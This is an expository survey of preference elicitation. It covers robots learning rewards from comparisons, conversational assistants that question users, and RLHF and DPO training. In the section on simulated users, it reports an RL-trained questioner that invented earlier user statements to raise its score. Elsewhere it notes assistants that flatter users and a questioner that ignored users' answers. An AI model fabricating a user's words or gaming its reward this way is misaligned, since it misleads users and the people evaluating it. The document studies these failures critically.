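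In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) object that this puts the work back on someone who has already struggled to demonstrate the task. Their robot makes the same diagnosis but asks for comparisons instead. Before the first question, it edits its estimate by keeping what it learned about features the person demonstrated consistently, making the distribution flat for the unclear ones, and holding the weights of irrelevant ones near zero. Without this edit, the robot might start out confident that the laptop hardly matters and spend its first few questions correcting that. After the edit, nearly all the uncertainty is about the laptop, so the usual information-gain rule picks motions that differ in their distance from it.

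The researchers tested the edit in two simulated scenes, with an arm carrying a coffee cup in one and a sharp utensil in the other. They tried every choice of one or two unclear features out of four, which made 20 cases across the two scenes. Compared with standard active learning from the same demonstrations, the edited estimate led to motions that scored 13.0% better on average after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. These averages are a better guide to what a designer can expect than the largest gap, 30.8%, which came after four questions in one case where the unclear features were the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

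The edit can also do harm. If the robot wrongly flags a feature that the person demonstrated well, it discards good information and does worse at first, until her answers replace it.

### Telling people what to look at

The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* can also tell the person to focus on the unclear feature when she compares two motions. This changes what her answer means, so the response model has to change too. The chance that she picks motion A over motion B becomes

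P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βₗwₗ(φₗ(A) − φₗ(B)))),

where φₗ is the value of feature *l*, wₗ is its weight, and βₗ measures how much attention she pays to it. If every βₗ is the same, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If the robot tells her to focus on the laptop, it sets βₗ to zero for everything else.

The coffee routes show why the robot's model of the owner's choices has to match the instruction she is given. An owner with θ = 0.25 who weighs everything picks A over B 62% of the time, because A is shorter. If she considers only the laptop, she picks B 62% of the time. A robot that assumed she was still weighing length would eventually estimate θ as 0.75, three times its true value.

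Focused answers also give the robot less information. If the owner ignores length, she should pick B over A whatever her θ is, so the robot can learn the size of θ only from how often she picks A by mistake. With β = 1, the question "A or B?" then gives 0.15 bits instead of 0.26. The benefit of focusing must come from people judging one feature more reliably than four. In the simulations with one unclear feature, explanations helped for the first few questions, but then the results declined. Merker and colleagues attribute the decline to missing information about how to balance that feature against the others, and suggest directing the person's attention to more features as the robot learns.

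Twelve people then compared simulated motions with and without each of the two changes, answering ten questions in each of two tasks. The edited estimate and the explanation both significantly improved the learned reward. They worked about equally well alone and best together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced reported workload from about 25 to about 17 out of 100.

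People didn't significantly prefer the explained version, though. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another liked doing the balancing themselves. Such people may well keep balancing after the robot tells them not to, and the model's inferences from their answers would then be wrong. The study also didn't test the diagnosis step, because a simulated person gave the demonstrations and the researchers told the robot which feature was unclear. It is still unknown how the whole method works when the robot has to diagnose a real person's teaching.

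Participants rated the physical demand of comparing motions at 3.8 out of 100, while a different group in the earlier demonstration study rated guiding the arm at 31.7. The difference in overall workload wasn't significant.

### Changing the room as well as the motion

*Asking Smarter Questions* picks its pairs from a bank of ready-made motions, which limits the comparisons it can offer. In one kitchen example, a robot arm carries a knife past a stove and a cat. Few motions in the bank stay clear of both, so few comparisons can teach the robot to balance avoiding the stove with avoiding the cat.

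*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates new motions for each question and also changes the scene in which they take place. The method draws several sets of weights from the robot's current beliefs and plans the motion that would be best under each set. It then shows the pair of motions with the highest information gain. For the coffee robot, the values 0.25, 1 and 3 would produce routes A, B and C, and the pair shown would be A and C.

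The scene limits what the robot can learn from any pair of routes. With the three original routes, an owner with θ = 0.1 and one with θ = 0.4 would answer every question the same way if neither made errors. If the robot imagines the laptop somewhere else, so that a detour of half a metre saves two seconds of exposure, the first owner would refuse the detour and the second would accept it. CRED searches for such layouts by trying some, fitting a Gaussian process to how informative the best question in each one was, and using the fitted model to choose which layouts to try next. This takes a lot of computation because the robot has to plan new motions for each layout.

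In the user study, 25 people answered six questions per task with each of three methods. The tasks involved an arm carrying coffee over a cluttered table and a delivery robot crossing a town. One comparison method chose the most informative pair from random motions in random layouts. The other showed the best motion under the robot's average estimate, with some random variation. Accuracy in the results table is the correlation between the learned reward and the researchers' intended reward, and all figures are medians.

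| | CRED | Random motions and layouts | Variations on the current best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, tabletop | **0.97** | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, delivery | **0.78** | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1–7) | **6.0** | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | **1.83** | 2.67 | 2.33 |

CRED's lead in accuracy was statistically significant except against random motions on the tabletop. Random motions had done better in the delivery simulations, where they were the only alternative that CRED failed to beat. They didn't have to reach the destination, so they covered a wider range of features, and a simulated user can score an aimless route as easily as a sensible one. Real people found these motions harder to interpret, which is a good reason not to choose a questioning method on simulated answers alone.

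### When researchers supply the preference

In the CRED study, the researchers assigned participants a "true" reward rather than using the participants' own preferences. They told participants to prefer arm motions that avoided electronics and delivery routes that avoided asphalt, and said that crossing grass might use more energy. In the user study for *Asking Smarter Questions*, participants likewise received four objectives, such as keeping the mug upright, and watched three motions that scored well on them.

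Having every participant act on the same preference gives the researchers a known answer to check against, as in the delivery game with the coins and sheep. It also means that a difference between two methods can't come from one method's participants having simpler preferences. A small study becomes more useful too, since 25 people with 25 different preferences would be much harder to compare.

But the score depends on exact numbers, and participants heard only a sentence. CRED's delivery reward subtracts 5 for each unit of asphalt, 2 for grass and 1 for path length, and participants couldn't have worked out the 2 from a remark about energy. Someone who avoided grass as strongly as asphalt would have followed the instructions reasonably well, yet even a perfect estimate of her weights would score only about 0.92, if all the features varied independently over the same range. That isn't enough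 to explain a median of 0.78, but some of the measured error may come from differences between participants' own weights and CRED's, rather than from mistakes in estimating them.

More importantly, the study can't test the difficulties that arise when people's preferences are real. The assigned reward is defined as a weighted sum of listed features, so the assumed form of the reward is always correct. Participants don't have to work out what they want, and they have no reason to find two motions incomparable. Tung and colleagues suggest that a few outliers in the tabletop task came from people who didn't follow the instructions. In someone's home, an answer like that might be the first sign of a preference the designer had missed.

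The study is decent evidence that CRED identifies a known, simple preference in fewer questions than competing methods, but weak evidence that six questions are enough to identify a person's own preferences. Testing that would require a round in which participants answer for themselves.

### Suggestions that get better

An informative question can be frustrating to answer. After "A or C?", for example, a coffee owner with θ = 1 still hasn't seen route B, her favourite. Dennler and colleagues explain that this gets worse as the estimate improves, because maximising information gain selects motions that look equally good under the current estimate but differ as much as possible in other ways. With a weighted sum, those motions tend to be mediocre, so the robot keeps showing the person options she doesn't want.

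CMA-ES-IG is based on an optimiser called CMA-ES, which searches for good motions directly. CMA-ES keeps a normal distribution over motion features, shows a person a few samples, and shifts the distribution towards the ones she ranks highest. Plain CMA-ES often shows motions that look almost the same, so people make mistakes when ranking them. CMA-ES-IG draws many samples, sorts them into as many clusters as there are motions to show, and shows the centre of each. This makes the motions easier to tell apart, and they should improve as the distribution moves.

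Fourteen people used three methods (information gain, CMA-ES and CMA-ES-IG) to teach a robot arm to hand over a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small tabletop robot to gesture happiness, sadness or anger. They taught the robots by ranking three motions at a time. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated how well the robot adapted to them at 5.18 for CMA-ES-IG, significantly higher than the 4.69 for CMA-ES and 4.48 for information gain. They also found CMA-ES-IG significantly easier to use than CMA-ES, and ranked it first overall.

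Participants in this study acted on their own preferences, so the researchers had no true reward to compare with the learned one and could only ask how the process felt. In simulation, information gain learned more accurately when motions had four or eight features, while CMA-ES-IG did better with 16 or 32. The handovers and gestures had four and six features, so the method people liked may not have learned their preferences most accurately. Dennler and colleagues report that CMA-ES-IG was never more than 0.03 worse than the alternatives in four simulated robot tasks. However, their averages for choosing a robot's voice show a gap of 0.05, with agreement between the learned and true weights at 0.80 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.85 for information gain.

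Accurate weights matter most if the robot will reuse them for other decisions, as with the choice between information gain and the value of information. They matter less to someone choosing a single gesture, who only needs to find a good one. CMA-ES-IG is also much faster when there are many features. With 32 features, it took about 5 ms to produce a question, while information gain took over 6 s, which is a long time for a user to wait between questions.

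### Judging with the body

People can't judge some robot behaviour by watching it. In 2020, Maegan Tucker and co-authors asked people to walk in a lower-body exoskeleton, a powered frame that moves the wearer's legs, and say which of two gaits they preferred. Wearers could also suggest improvements. The researchers chose comparisons because walking in an exoskeleton is so unfamiliar that people find it hard to score a gait numerically. In a 2023 trial, Ung Hee Lee and co-authors tuned four settings of an ankle exoskeleton in a similar way, and the wearers' preferred settings stabilised after an average of 43 comparisons.

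The other common approach is to tune an exoskeleton to minimise the energy its wearer uses. Dennler and colleagues note that researchers have also done this with CMA-ES. Energy use can be measured without asking the wearer's opinion, but it leaves out comfort and whether she feels about to fall. When she compares settings, her answer reflects all of these at once, though it doesn't show which one decided it.

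The wearer also compares a gait she is feeling now with one she has to remember. Meanwhile, she is getting tired and learning to walk in the device, so she might answer an early question differently an hour later. Repeating some early questions would help to detect this, but she would have to walk again for each one. An animation can't replace the walk, so the researchers can only ask about gaits that are safe enough to try.

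### Features that nobody listed

Flattening the estimate for an unclear feature helps only if that feature is on the robot's list of features, because a wide spread can show up only in something the robot measures. The language model in *Asking Smarter Questions* can remove features from the list but never adds any. A listed feature can also measure the wrong thing. The kitchen robot measured its distance to the centre of the cooktop, so it could pass close to the edge of the stove and still appear to be keeping well away.

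A missing feature may not even make the answers look odd. Suppose the coffee owner has a θ of 0.25, but route A blocks the printer. She picks B over A because of the printer, and B over C because C is long. Both answers fit θ = 1, so the robot would discover the mistake only by asking about routes that don't pass the printer. If it offers her a 3.5 m route with one second near the laptop or a 4 m route with none, she takes the shorter route, while an owner with θ = 1 should take the longer one.

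Changing the layout between questions, as CRED does, could expose this kind of coincidence. But CRED picks layouts that are informative about the features it already has, so it would find the printer only by luck. Merker and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a robot checks how well its possible rewards explain a person's behaviour and flags behaviour that none of them explains. This can show that something is missing, but a person still has to identify it.

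Features can also be learned from data instead of listed by hand. Dennler and colleagues trained a neural network to compress 1,000 recorded handovers into four numbers each, and used those numbers as features. The designer doesn't have to think of the features, but the network keeps whatever varies most in the recordings, which may not be what people care about. The numbers also have no names, so the robot couldn't tell its owner which one it was unsure about.

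### Motions the robot never shows

Safety filters create a similar gap in the data. A robot that asks about preferences by physically performing motions needs a filter to block dangerous ones, so its owner never gets a chance to reject them. Merker and colleagues give this as their reason for showing all the motions in simulation.

The coffee robot example shows how the gap can mislead. Suppose a filter blocks any route with more than one second near the laptop, so the robot can only ask about B and C. The owner thinks one second is fine and three is reckless, and she picks B over C five times. With β = 1 and the usual starting probabilities, the robot now assigns 68% probability to θ = 0.25 and almost none to θ = 3. Averaged over these probabilities, route A scores slightly higher than B. If the filter is removed after the interview, the robot therefore takes A, which one question about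 A would have prevented.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that a lack of bad examples has already made robot reward models score too highly. They used real robot trials rated by people to test three models that score a robot's progress from video. When the robot had to pick something up and put it down, the models agreed with people about which of two attempts was better 72–77% of the time. For tool use, they agreed 52–62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot lifted a lid as instructed but knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid, and all three models still gave the attempt high scores.

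Examples of failure helped one model, but some kinds helped more than others. Written descriptions of what could go wrong made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. On harder tasks, such as pouring and tool use, the model also needed scores showing when each attempt went wrong, which improved accuracy by about 10%.

This is only indirect evidence about preference questions, since none of the three models learned from a person comparing motions in an interview. One was a prompted GPT-5 with no special training on successful robots, so a shortage of failures in robot datasets can't be the whole explanation. The problem in the coffee example can still arise without a neural network, because any method that extrapolates from safe motions has to estimate how bad the unsafe ones are.

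Simulation lets people reject dangerous motions without anyone getting hurt, but it changes what they see. CRED drew its motions as arrows over a picture of the scene. The arrows show whether a path crosses a laptop, but not how it feels when a robot arm swings past at speed. Tian and colleagues also want laboratories to stop throwing away recordings of unplanned failures. A designer could include such recordings in an interview, so that the robot learns how much its owner minds a real spill without putting her near one.

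## Eliciting preferences in conversation for personal decisions

Someone who asks a chatbot for help choosing a flat, a film or a pension fund can describe what she wants in her own words, whereas a robot arm has to show its owner two motions before she can choose between them. The chatbot can ask open questions ("What are you looking for?") or closed ones ("Furnished or unfurnished?"). It turns her replies into a form such as a written profile, a list of rules or a utility function, which it uses to compare the options and recommend one.

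But a language model can produce any number of sensible-sounding questions whose answers make no difference.

### Which question would change the recommendation

Suppose a tenant tells an assistant she wants a bright one-bedroom flat for under £1,450 a month, not too far from her office. Three flats qualify. The assistant assumes an hour of commuting is as bad for her as paying £10. It doesn't know whether she goes to the office one, three or five days a week, and treats these as equally likely. The last three columns add the cost of her travel time to the rent, assuming a four-week month.

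| Flat | Rent | Journey each way | Monthly cost, 1 day a week | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | £1,400 | 15 min | £1,420 | £1,460 | **£1,500** |
| Middle | £1,320 | 30 min | £1,360 | **£1,440** | £1,520 |
| Far | £1,240 | 60 min | **£1,320** | £1,480 | £1,640 |

If the assistant asks nothing, it should recommend the middle flat, which has the lowest average cost. It could ask the user what her ideal home feels like, and she might reply at length about morning light and plants. All three flats are bright, so nothing she says about light would change the recommendation.

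Asking a renter whether a short commute matters more than a low rent can lead an assistant to recommend the wrong flat, because a question about attributes leaves out the amounts. If she says the commute matters more but only goes to the office on Tuesdays, the assistant recommends the near flat, which costs her £100 a month more than the far one. Asking which of the two flats she would take is a question about items, and it includes the amounts. Her answer saves her £13 a month on average if she works out the costs correctly, but she has to compare two listings first. Asking how many days a week she goes to the office saves her £20, and she can answer without comparing anything.

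Her answer also determines what to ask next. If she goes in one day a week, the far flat is best unless she would pay more than £20 to avoid an hour of travel, so the assistant probably doesn't need to ask how much she dislikes trains. If she goes in five days a week, it should ask, because the middle flat becomes the best at £5 an hour. Before recommending any flat, the assistant should also ask about anything that would rule it out, such as whether she has a cat if the landlord doesn't allow pets.

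Attribute questions are useful because their answers apply to flats that aren't on the market yet. They work best when they ask for a fact or state the amounts, as in "Would you pay £160 a month more to save 45 minutes each way?"

### Prompting the model, or keeping track outside it

The simplest way to build such an assistant is to prompt a language model to ask about the user's preferences. The model reads the conversation so far, writes another question, and eventually makes a recommendation. The transcript is the only record of what the model has learned, and the system does not calculate whether a question is worth asking.

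The alternative is to keep an explicit list of possible preferences and let an ordinary program choose the question. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, do this for film recommendations, where each possible preference is a paragraph describing someone's tastes. Each round has five steps:

1. The language model writes several different profiles that fit the answers so far. The program treats them as equally likely.
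2. The model proposes eight multiple-choice questions.
3. For each question, the model estimates how likely a person with each profile would be to give each answer. The program uses these estimates to calculate the information gain, as in the coffee example.
4. The assistant asks the question with the highest information gain.
5. The program discards any profile that gave the person's actual answer less than a 20% chance, and the model writes new ones.

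The last step matters because language models can fail to account for earlier answers. In a guessing game, earlier answers had established that the mystery person was a man associated with civil rights, but GPT-4o-mini's list of candidates still included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks, so the program removed them.

The third step avoids questions whose answers are merely unpredictable, such as one about the user's favourite ice cream. When Choudhury and colleagues scored questions only by how unpredictable the answers were, the film recommendations were no better than with plain prompting.

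They tested the full method on 200 profiles that a language model wrote from real people's film ratings. Another model played each person, answered five questions, and scored ten recommended films from 1 to 5. Films recommended by the full method scored higher than those from plain prompting, most clearly when the questioner and the simulated person were different kinds of model. The paper shows these scores only in a plot, and describes plain prompting as a stronger baseline here than in the game of 20 Questions.

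In 20 Questions, GPT-4o identified 45 of 100 celebrities with plain prompting and 86 with the full method. It identified 50 when it saw the same kind of candidate questions but chose between them by its own judgement. For animals, the corresponding figures were 45, 93 and 70. Calculating the information gain therefore accounted for much of the improvement. However, a celebrity's identity is a clearer target than someone's taste in films. The full method was also slower, taking about two and a half hours for the 100 animal games with another model, compared with 26 minutes for plain prompting.

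### From sentences to a utility function

A paragraph about someone's tastes can't show exactly how much return she would give up to reduce risk, so *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear utility function to choose investment portfolios. Each dimension of the function, such as risk tolerance, combines measured features of a portfolio, such as its volatility and share of equities. The system keeps 200 possible sets of weights for these dimensions, each with a probability, and rules for preferences that don't fit a weighted sum. A hard rule such as "nothing above 40% risk" removes portfolios, while a soft rule lowers the probability of weights that break it.

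GUIDE first tries to find out which dimensions matter to the investor. It then asks her to compare two portfolios or two dimensions, or checks a possible rule, whichever should most reduce its uncertainty about the ranking of portfolios. The language model puts the chosen question into words. It also translates free text into evidence about the weights, so a remark like "I love volatility" shifts the same 200 probabilities as a choice between portfolios.

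To test the system, Tiwari and colleagues had a language model play five investors, including a cautious retiree and someone who cared about sustainability. Each investor had a hidden linear utility function and went through 50 conversations of 15 questions with each method. The two older methods in the table are OPEN, which asks for comparisons based on features a language model invented, and PEBOL, which estimates the value of each portfolio from yes-or-no answers. The numbers are average regret, so lower is better.

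| Questions answered | OPEN | PEBOL | GUIDE with portfolio comparisons only | The same, with survey data and a search for new dimensions | Full GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.651 | 0.442 | 0.279 | **0.278** |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.461 | 0.233 | 0.042 | **0.038** |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.348 | 0.077 | **0.027** | 0.081 |

GUIDE's lead over OPEN and PEBOL is hard to interpret because GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7, while the other two used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Comparing versions of GUIDE is more informative. Adding data from a national survey of investors, meant to give the system a sensible starting point, made almost no difference on its own (0.444 after one question, compared with 0.442). The improvement came when the system could also search for new dimensions. No version did that without the survey data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the data helped.

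The full system's regret more than doubled between the fifth and fifteenth questions, and ended up no better than the simplest version's. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that later questions of a rarely used type looked informative but disturbed an estimate that was already good. Ten extra questions can thus waste an investor's time and also give her a worse portfolio. In normal use, GUIDE stops asking questions once the ranking of portfolios has settled.

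Tiwari and colleagues also compared GUIDE with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini, which asked their own questions. GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner for two of the five investors and was competitive for the others. This is weaker support for explicit probabilities than the 20 Questions results. The explicit weights also let a developer see which dimension led to a recommendation and correct it.

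### Starting from what other people want

An assistant usually has no information about a new user but can have a lot about other people. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, use this information to decide how to write an answer. Their method, CAPE, considers 15 criteria for each task, such as humour, formal definitions and real-world examples. It assumes that each user cares about only a few of these (two to four on average).

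CAPE uses other people's complete profiles to learn which preferences tend to go together. If a new user strongly dislikes a conversational tone, for example, she is more likely to want formal definitions, so CAPE asks about those next. After five questions, it predicts her whole profile, including criteria it never asked about, and a language model writes the answer to match. CAPE's statistical model has only about 12,000 parameters.

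The tests used simulated users and problems from medicine, mathematics, social reasoning and common sense. In the table, an answer written with no information about the user scores 0, and one written from the user's true profile scores 100.

| Method | Questions asked | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
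| The same model, trained by reinforcement learning | 5 | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| Population average | 0 | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| CAPE | 5 | **77** | **80** | **87** | **78** |

Using the population average, without asking the user any questions, already works well, with a mean score of about 76. CAPE's five questions raise it to about 81. Only part of that gain comes from choosing the questions well, since five chosen questions worked about as well as six random ones. The prompted model's low scores make prompting look worse than it is, because the model was small and had no information about other users' preferences.

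If a designer has good data about what people generally want, it may be better to start with a sensible default and ask only a few questions. This is less attractive when an unusual preference matters a lot. For example, a default based on the average tenant could leave out the step-free entrance that a tenant who uses a wheelchair needs.

### Rules that outlast the conversation

A household assistant can't question its user before every task. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that turns a short conversation into a numbered list of rules for later decisions. CLIPR starts with example tasks that have several acceptable solutions. It looks for ways the solutions differ that the user hasn't mentioned, such as whether a drink is hot or cold, asks about them, and writes the rules. A different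 language model can use the same list.

With simulated users, CLIPR chose the preferred action in 83% of kitchen tasks, 48% of tidying tasks and 67% of fetching tasks, averaged over four language models. GATE, which also asks open questions but works directly from the transcript, scored 64%, 34% and 60%. In the kitchen tasks, however, giving the model ten examples with the correct answers matched CLIPR's 83%.

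CLIPR can ask more questions if its decisions get worse, and it changes a rule only if the revised list of rules does at least as well on decisions the user has already judged. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, this check rejected 25 of 33 proposed changes. The check depends on the user accepting or correcting each decision, which is more work than users might expect from the initial conversation.

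Hyk and Saisubramanian also tested CLIPR with 30 people, aged 18 to 30. On kitchen tasks similar to the examples, it made the right choice 84% of the time, compared with 70% for GATE and 61% for CIPHER, which learns from users' corrections. On less familiar tasks, CLIPR scored 87%, GATE 85% and CIPHER 81%, and only CLIPR's lead over CIPHER was statistically significant. So the rules were clearly better than the transcript for familiar tasks, but the study doesn't show that they transfer better to new ones.

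An excerpt from one conversation shows how rules can overgeneralise. Asked about drinks with a meal, a participant said, "Cold, always." CLIPR's rule was "Always serve drinks cold", which would also apply to a morning coffee. The participant also wanted to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, which CLIPR changed to "after lunch". All but one of the 30 participants agreed that their rules accurately represented their preferences, but people can easily approve a short list without thinking of the exceptions. Rules could be improved by keeping the original condition ("with meals") and testing them with a case just outside it, such as coffee at breakfast.

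### When a language model plays the user

Most of these results come from simulated users, who can answer far more questions than people would. GUIDE's five simulated investors answered a total of 3,750 questions for each method. But researchers designed the preferences to suit the test, as in the robot studies with assigned rewards. GUIDE's investors had linear utility functions, and CLIPR's simulated user was instructed never to invent preferences outside a fixed profile.

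Real people may have no fixed profile, and the conversation can change what they want. A simulated user can also be too accommodating. When Bose and colleagues used one that elaborated on its answers, the questioner trained by reinforcement learning invented earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them. This raised the questioner's score without revealing what the user wanted, so they used simulated users that answered briefly and offered no extra information.

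Before relying on such a test, a designer could give the simulated user a few false statements about its earlier answers and check whether it objects. Even if it does, measuring how much a real person trusts a recommendation after answering questions requires an experiment with people.

### What being asked does to people

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to use an assistant for everyday decisions. Each person received three of six scenarios: buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, planning a trip to New York, renting a flat, buying a car and arranging a group dinner. Every scenario involved three smaller decisions, each with a firm requirement. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before seeing a recommendation, and the other half saw a recommendation straight away.

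Two of the three recommendations each participant saw broke one of the stated requirements, but the assistant always respected the preferences people had just given. For example, someone who wanted to install the smart lock herself would receive a plan for doing so, but the lock would take two weeks to arrive when she needed it within one.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 81 s | 55 s |
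| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, although they reported no more trust in the assistant. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the assistant chose at random any preference it didn't ask about, which gave people who received no questions more reason to request changes. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of being asked from that of getting a more suitable recommendation.

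A second comparison, among people who had answered questions, better isolates the effect. They accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the mistake was in a part of the decision they had been asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. They also identified the mistake less often when they had been asked about that part (23% compared with 37%). Both kinds of recommendation matched the two preferences people had given, and the third was set at random, so a better overall match can't explain the difference. People seem to check a topic less carefully once the assistant has asked them about it.

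Telling users to be careful may not help much, since 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI. A better safeguard is to show each requirement next to the evidence of whether the recommendation meets it, such as "needed within 7 days; arrives in 14". A program can also reject options that break a requirement, as GUIDE does with its hard rules, if the system has recorded the requirement correctly.

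### Bad questions and ignored answers

Asking questions can make an assistant less helpful. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation of leading models in which 29% of attempts to learn a user's preferences produced responses that matched those preferences less well than a generic answer. In one of their own examples, a questioner trained by reinforcement learning asked eight simulated users with different preferences the same first three questions about a medical problem. None of the users cared about any of those topics. Each user answered four of the five questions in the conversation with "I don't have a strong preference", but the questioner continued with its usual list.

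An assistant can avoid some of this if its prompt requires it to work out, before asking a question, which option it would recommend after each possible answer. If the recommendation would be the same whatever the answer, it can skip the question. With the tenant, it would skip the question about her ideal home.

A leading question is harder to detect because it often gets a clear answer. If the assistant asks, "You'd want to be close to work, wouldn't you?", the tenant may agree out of politeness, and an assistant that tends to flatter users may then praise her choice. Asking how many days she commutes doesn't suggest an answer. The assistant should also ask what she wants before it mentions the flat it would recommend.

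The assistant can also ask a good question and then ignore the answer. The easiest way to show whether it used the answer is to tell the user what changed, as in "Since you only go into the office on Tuesdays, I've put the more distant flat first." The tenant can then correct the assistant if she is about to change jobs. If the assistant can't name a change, it either asked an unnecessary question or failed to use the answer.

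### People who have not made up their minds

All these methods assume that the user already has preferences to report. A tenant who has never commuted may not know how much she would mind an hour on the train, and asking her to compare more flats won't help her find out. Bose and colleagues say their method doesn't help people form preferences they haven't yet considered.

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) use a language model to guide people through a reflective dialogue, in which they criticise examples of an agent's behaviour, explain their reactions and work out what they want from the agent. Another model then uses each person's conversation to judge new behaviour on their behalf.

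For the tenant, the assistant could describe a winter weekday in each flat, including when she would leave home and what she could do with the rent she saved. It could then suggest that she try the longer journey once at rush hour. She would probably learn more from that than from another question, but an assistant built to finish in five questions would be less likely to suggest it.

An assistant that helps a user choose a flat also chooses which facts and examples she thinks about. If it starts with crowded trains, she may decide that she hates commuting, while starting with the lower rent may lead her to the opposite view. Neither answer would be an error that a response model could average out. The assistant could present the case for each flat, vary the order, and ask her again the next day. If she changes her mind, it should treat her preference as unsettled and not store a rule that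 she always wants to live near work.

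## Training language models on many people's feedback

A company training a chatbot has to settle most of the chatbot's behaviour before users have said anything, whereas an assistant helping a tenant choose a flat can ask her another question. The company therefore collects judgements from other people and trains the chatbot on all the judgements together. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which in its standard form treats the judgements as if they all came from one person.

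### The steps of RLHF

RLHF starts with a language model that can already answer prompts, usually because engineers have trained it to imitate good replies. The model writes two or more replies to each prompt, and people pick the one they prefer. Engineers then train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt *x* and a reply *y* and outputs a score *r*(*x*, *y*). They fit it by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss,

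loss = −average of log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)),

where *y*₁ is the reply a person picked, *y*₂ is the one she rejected, and σ is the logistic function. A pair adds 0.69 to the average if the reward model scores both replies equally, 0.13 if it puts her choice 2 points ahead, and 2.13 if it puts her choice 2 points behind.

In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its replies score well without drifting too far from where it started. It maximises

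average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − λ × KL(π, π₀),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the probabilities of different replies have moved. A larger λ makes drift more expensive. The best possible π has a simple form:

π(*y* | *x*) is proportional to π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/λ).

Suppose the starting model gives a vague reply 90% of the time and a clear one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the clear one 2 points higher. The trained model gives the clear reply 45% of the time when the penalty weight λ is 1, and 86% of the time when λ is 0.5. With no penalty, it gives the clear reply every time, even if some people prefer the vague one. Raheja and Pochhi call this preference collapse.

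Some information about people's preferences is lost before training starts. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that annotators often answer on a scale of five or eight points, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Engineers usually reduce this to "chosen" and "rejected", so a strong preference and a slight one count the same. The chosen reply is also only better than the one it was compared with, and both may be wrong.

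### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for the best π also works backwards. If π is the best model for some reward, that reward must be

*r*(*x*, *y*) = λ log(π(*y* | *x*)/π₀(*y* | *x*)) + a term that is the same for every reply to *x*.

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the extra term cancels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) substitutes the rest into the loss:

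loss = −average of log σ( λ log(π(*y*₁ | *x*)/π₀(*y*₁ | *x*)) − λ log(π(*y*₂ | *x*)/π₀(*y*₂ | *x*)) ).

Engineers can minimise this loss directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, by making chosen replies more likely and rejected ones less likely relative to the starting model. If 88% of people prefer the clear reply to the vague one, a gap of 2 points, DPO with λ = 1 also produces a model that gives the clear reply 45% of the time.

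The two methods are equivalent only under ideal conditions. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO builds the drift penalty into its final solution but doesn't apply it during training, which makes overfitting easier. DPO also usually learns from a fixed set of replies. If nobody compared the best kind of reply, the data doesn't push the model towards it. Reinforcement learning produces new replies during training, and the reward model scores them. A common compromise is to run DPO in rounds, with new replies and new comparisons each time.

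### Over-optimisation

A reward model can score replies that no one has judged, but it may score them wrongly. Suppose people's approval of a reply is 4*L* − *L*², where *L* is its length in hundreds of words, so they like 200 words best. If the comparisons include only replies of up to 100 words, the longer reply always wins, and the reward model learns to score replies as 3*L*.

| Length | Reward-model score | People's approval |
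|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 3 | 3 |
| 200 words | 6 | **4** |
| 300 words | 9 | 3 |
| 400 words | **12** | 0 |

Training helps at first, because the score and approval both rise up to 200 words. After that, the score keeps rising while approval falls, which is called *over-optimisation*. Raheja and Pochhi show it as a curve in which the true reward peaks and then declines as the model moves away from its starting point. The best-known measurements, published by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in 2022, used a larger reward model in place of people. The general pattern is convincing, but it is harder to know at what point real approval would start to fall.

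A larger λ keeps the model closer to its starting point, where the reward model is more reliable, but it limits good changes as well as bad ones. Testing the reward model on more of the old comparisons wouldn't reveal the problem, since the reward model in the table gets every pair of short replies right. In his course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" for this kind of reason.

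A better remedy is to collect new comparisons between replies from the latest version of the model. People would then prefer a 200-word reply to a 400-word one, and the reward model would learn the length beyond which longer replies are no longer better. Lambert says the need for such data is not well documented, although several early technical reports are consistent with it. Meta collected the comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

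### What human feedback does in 2026

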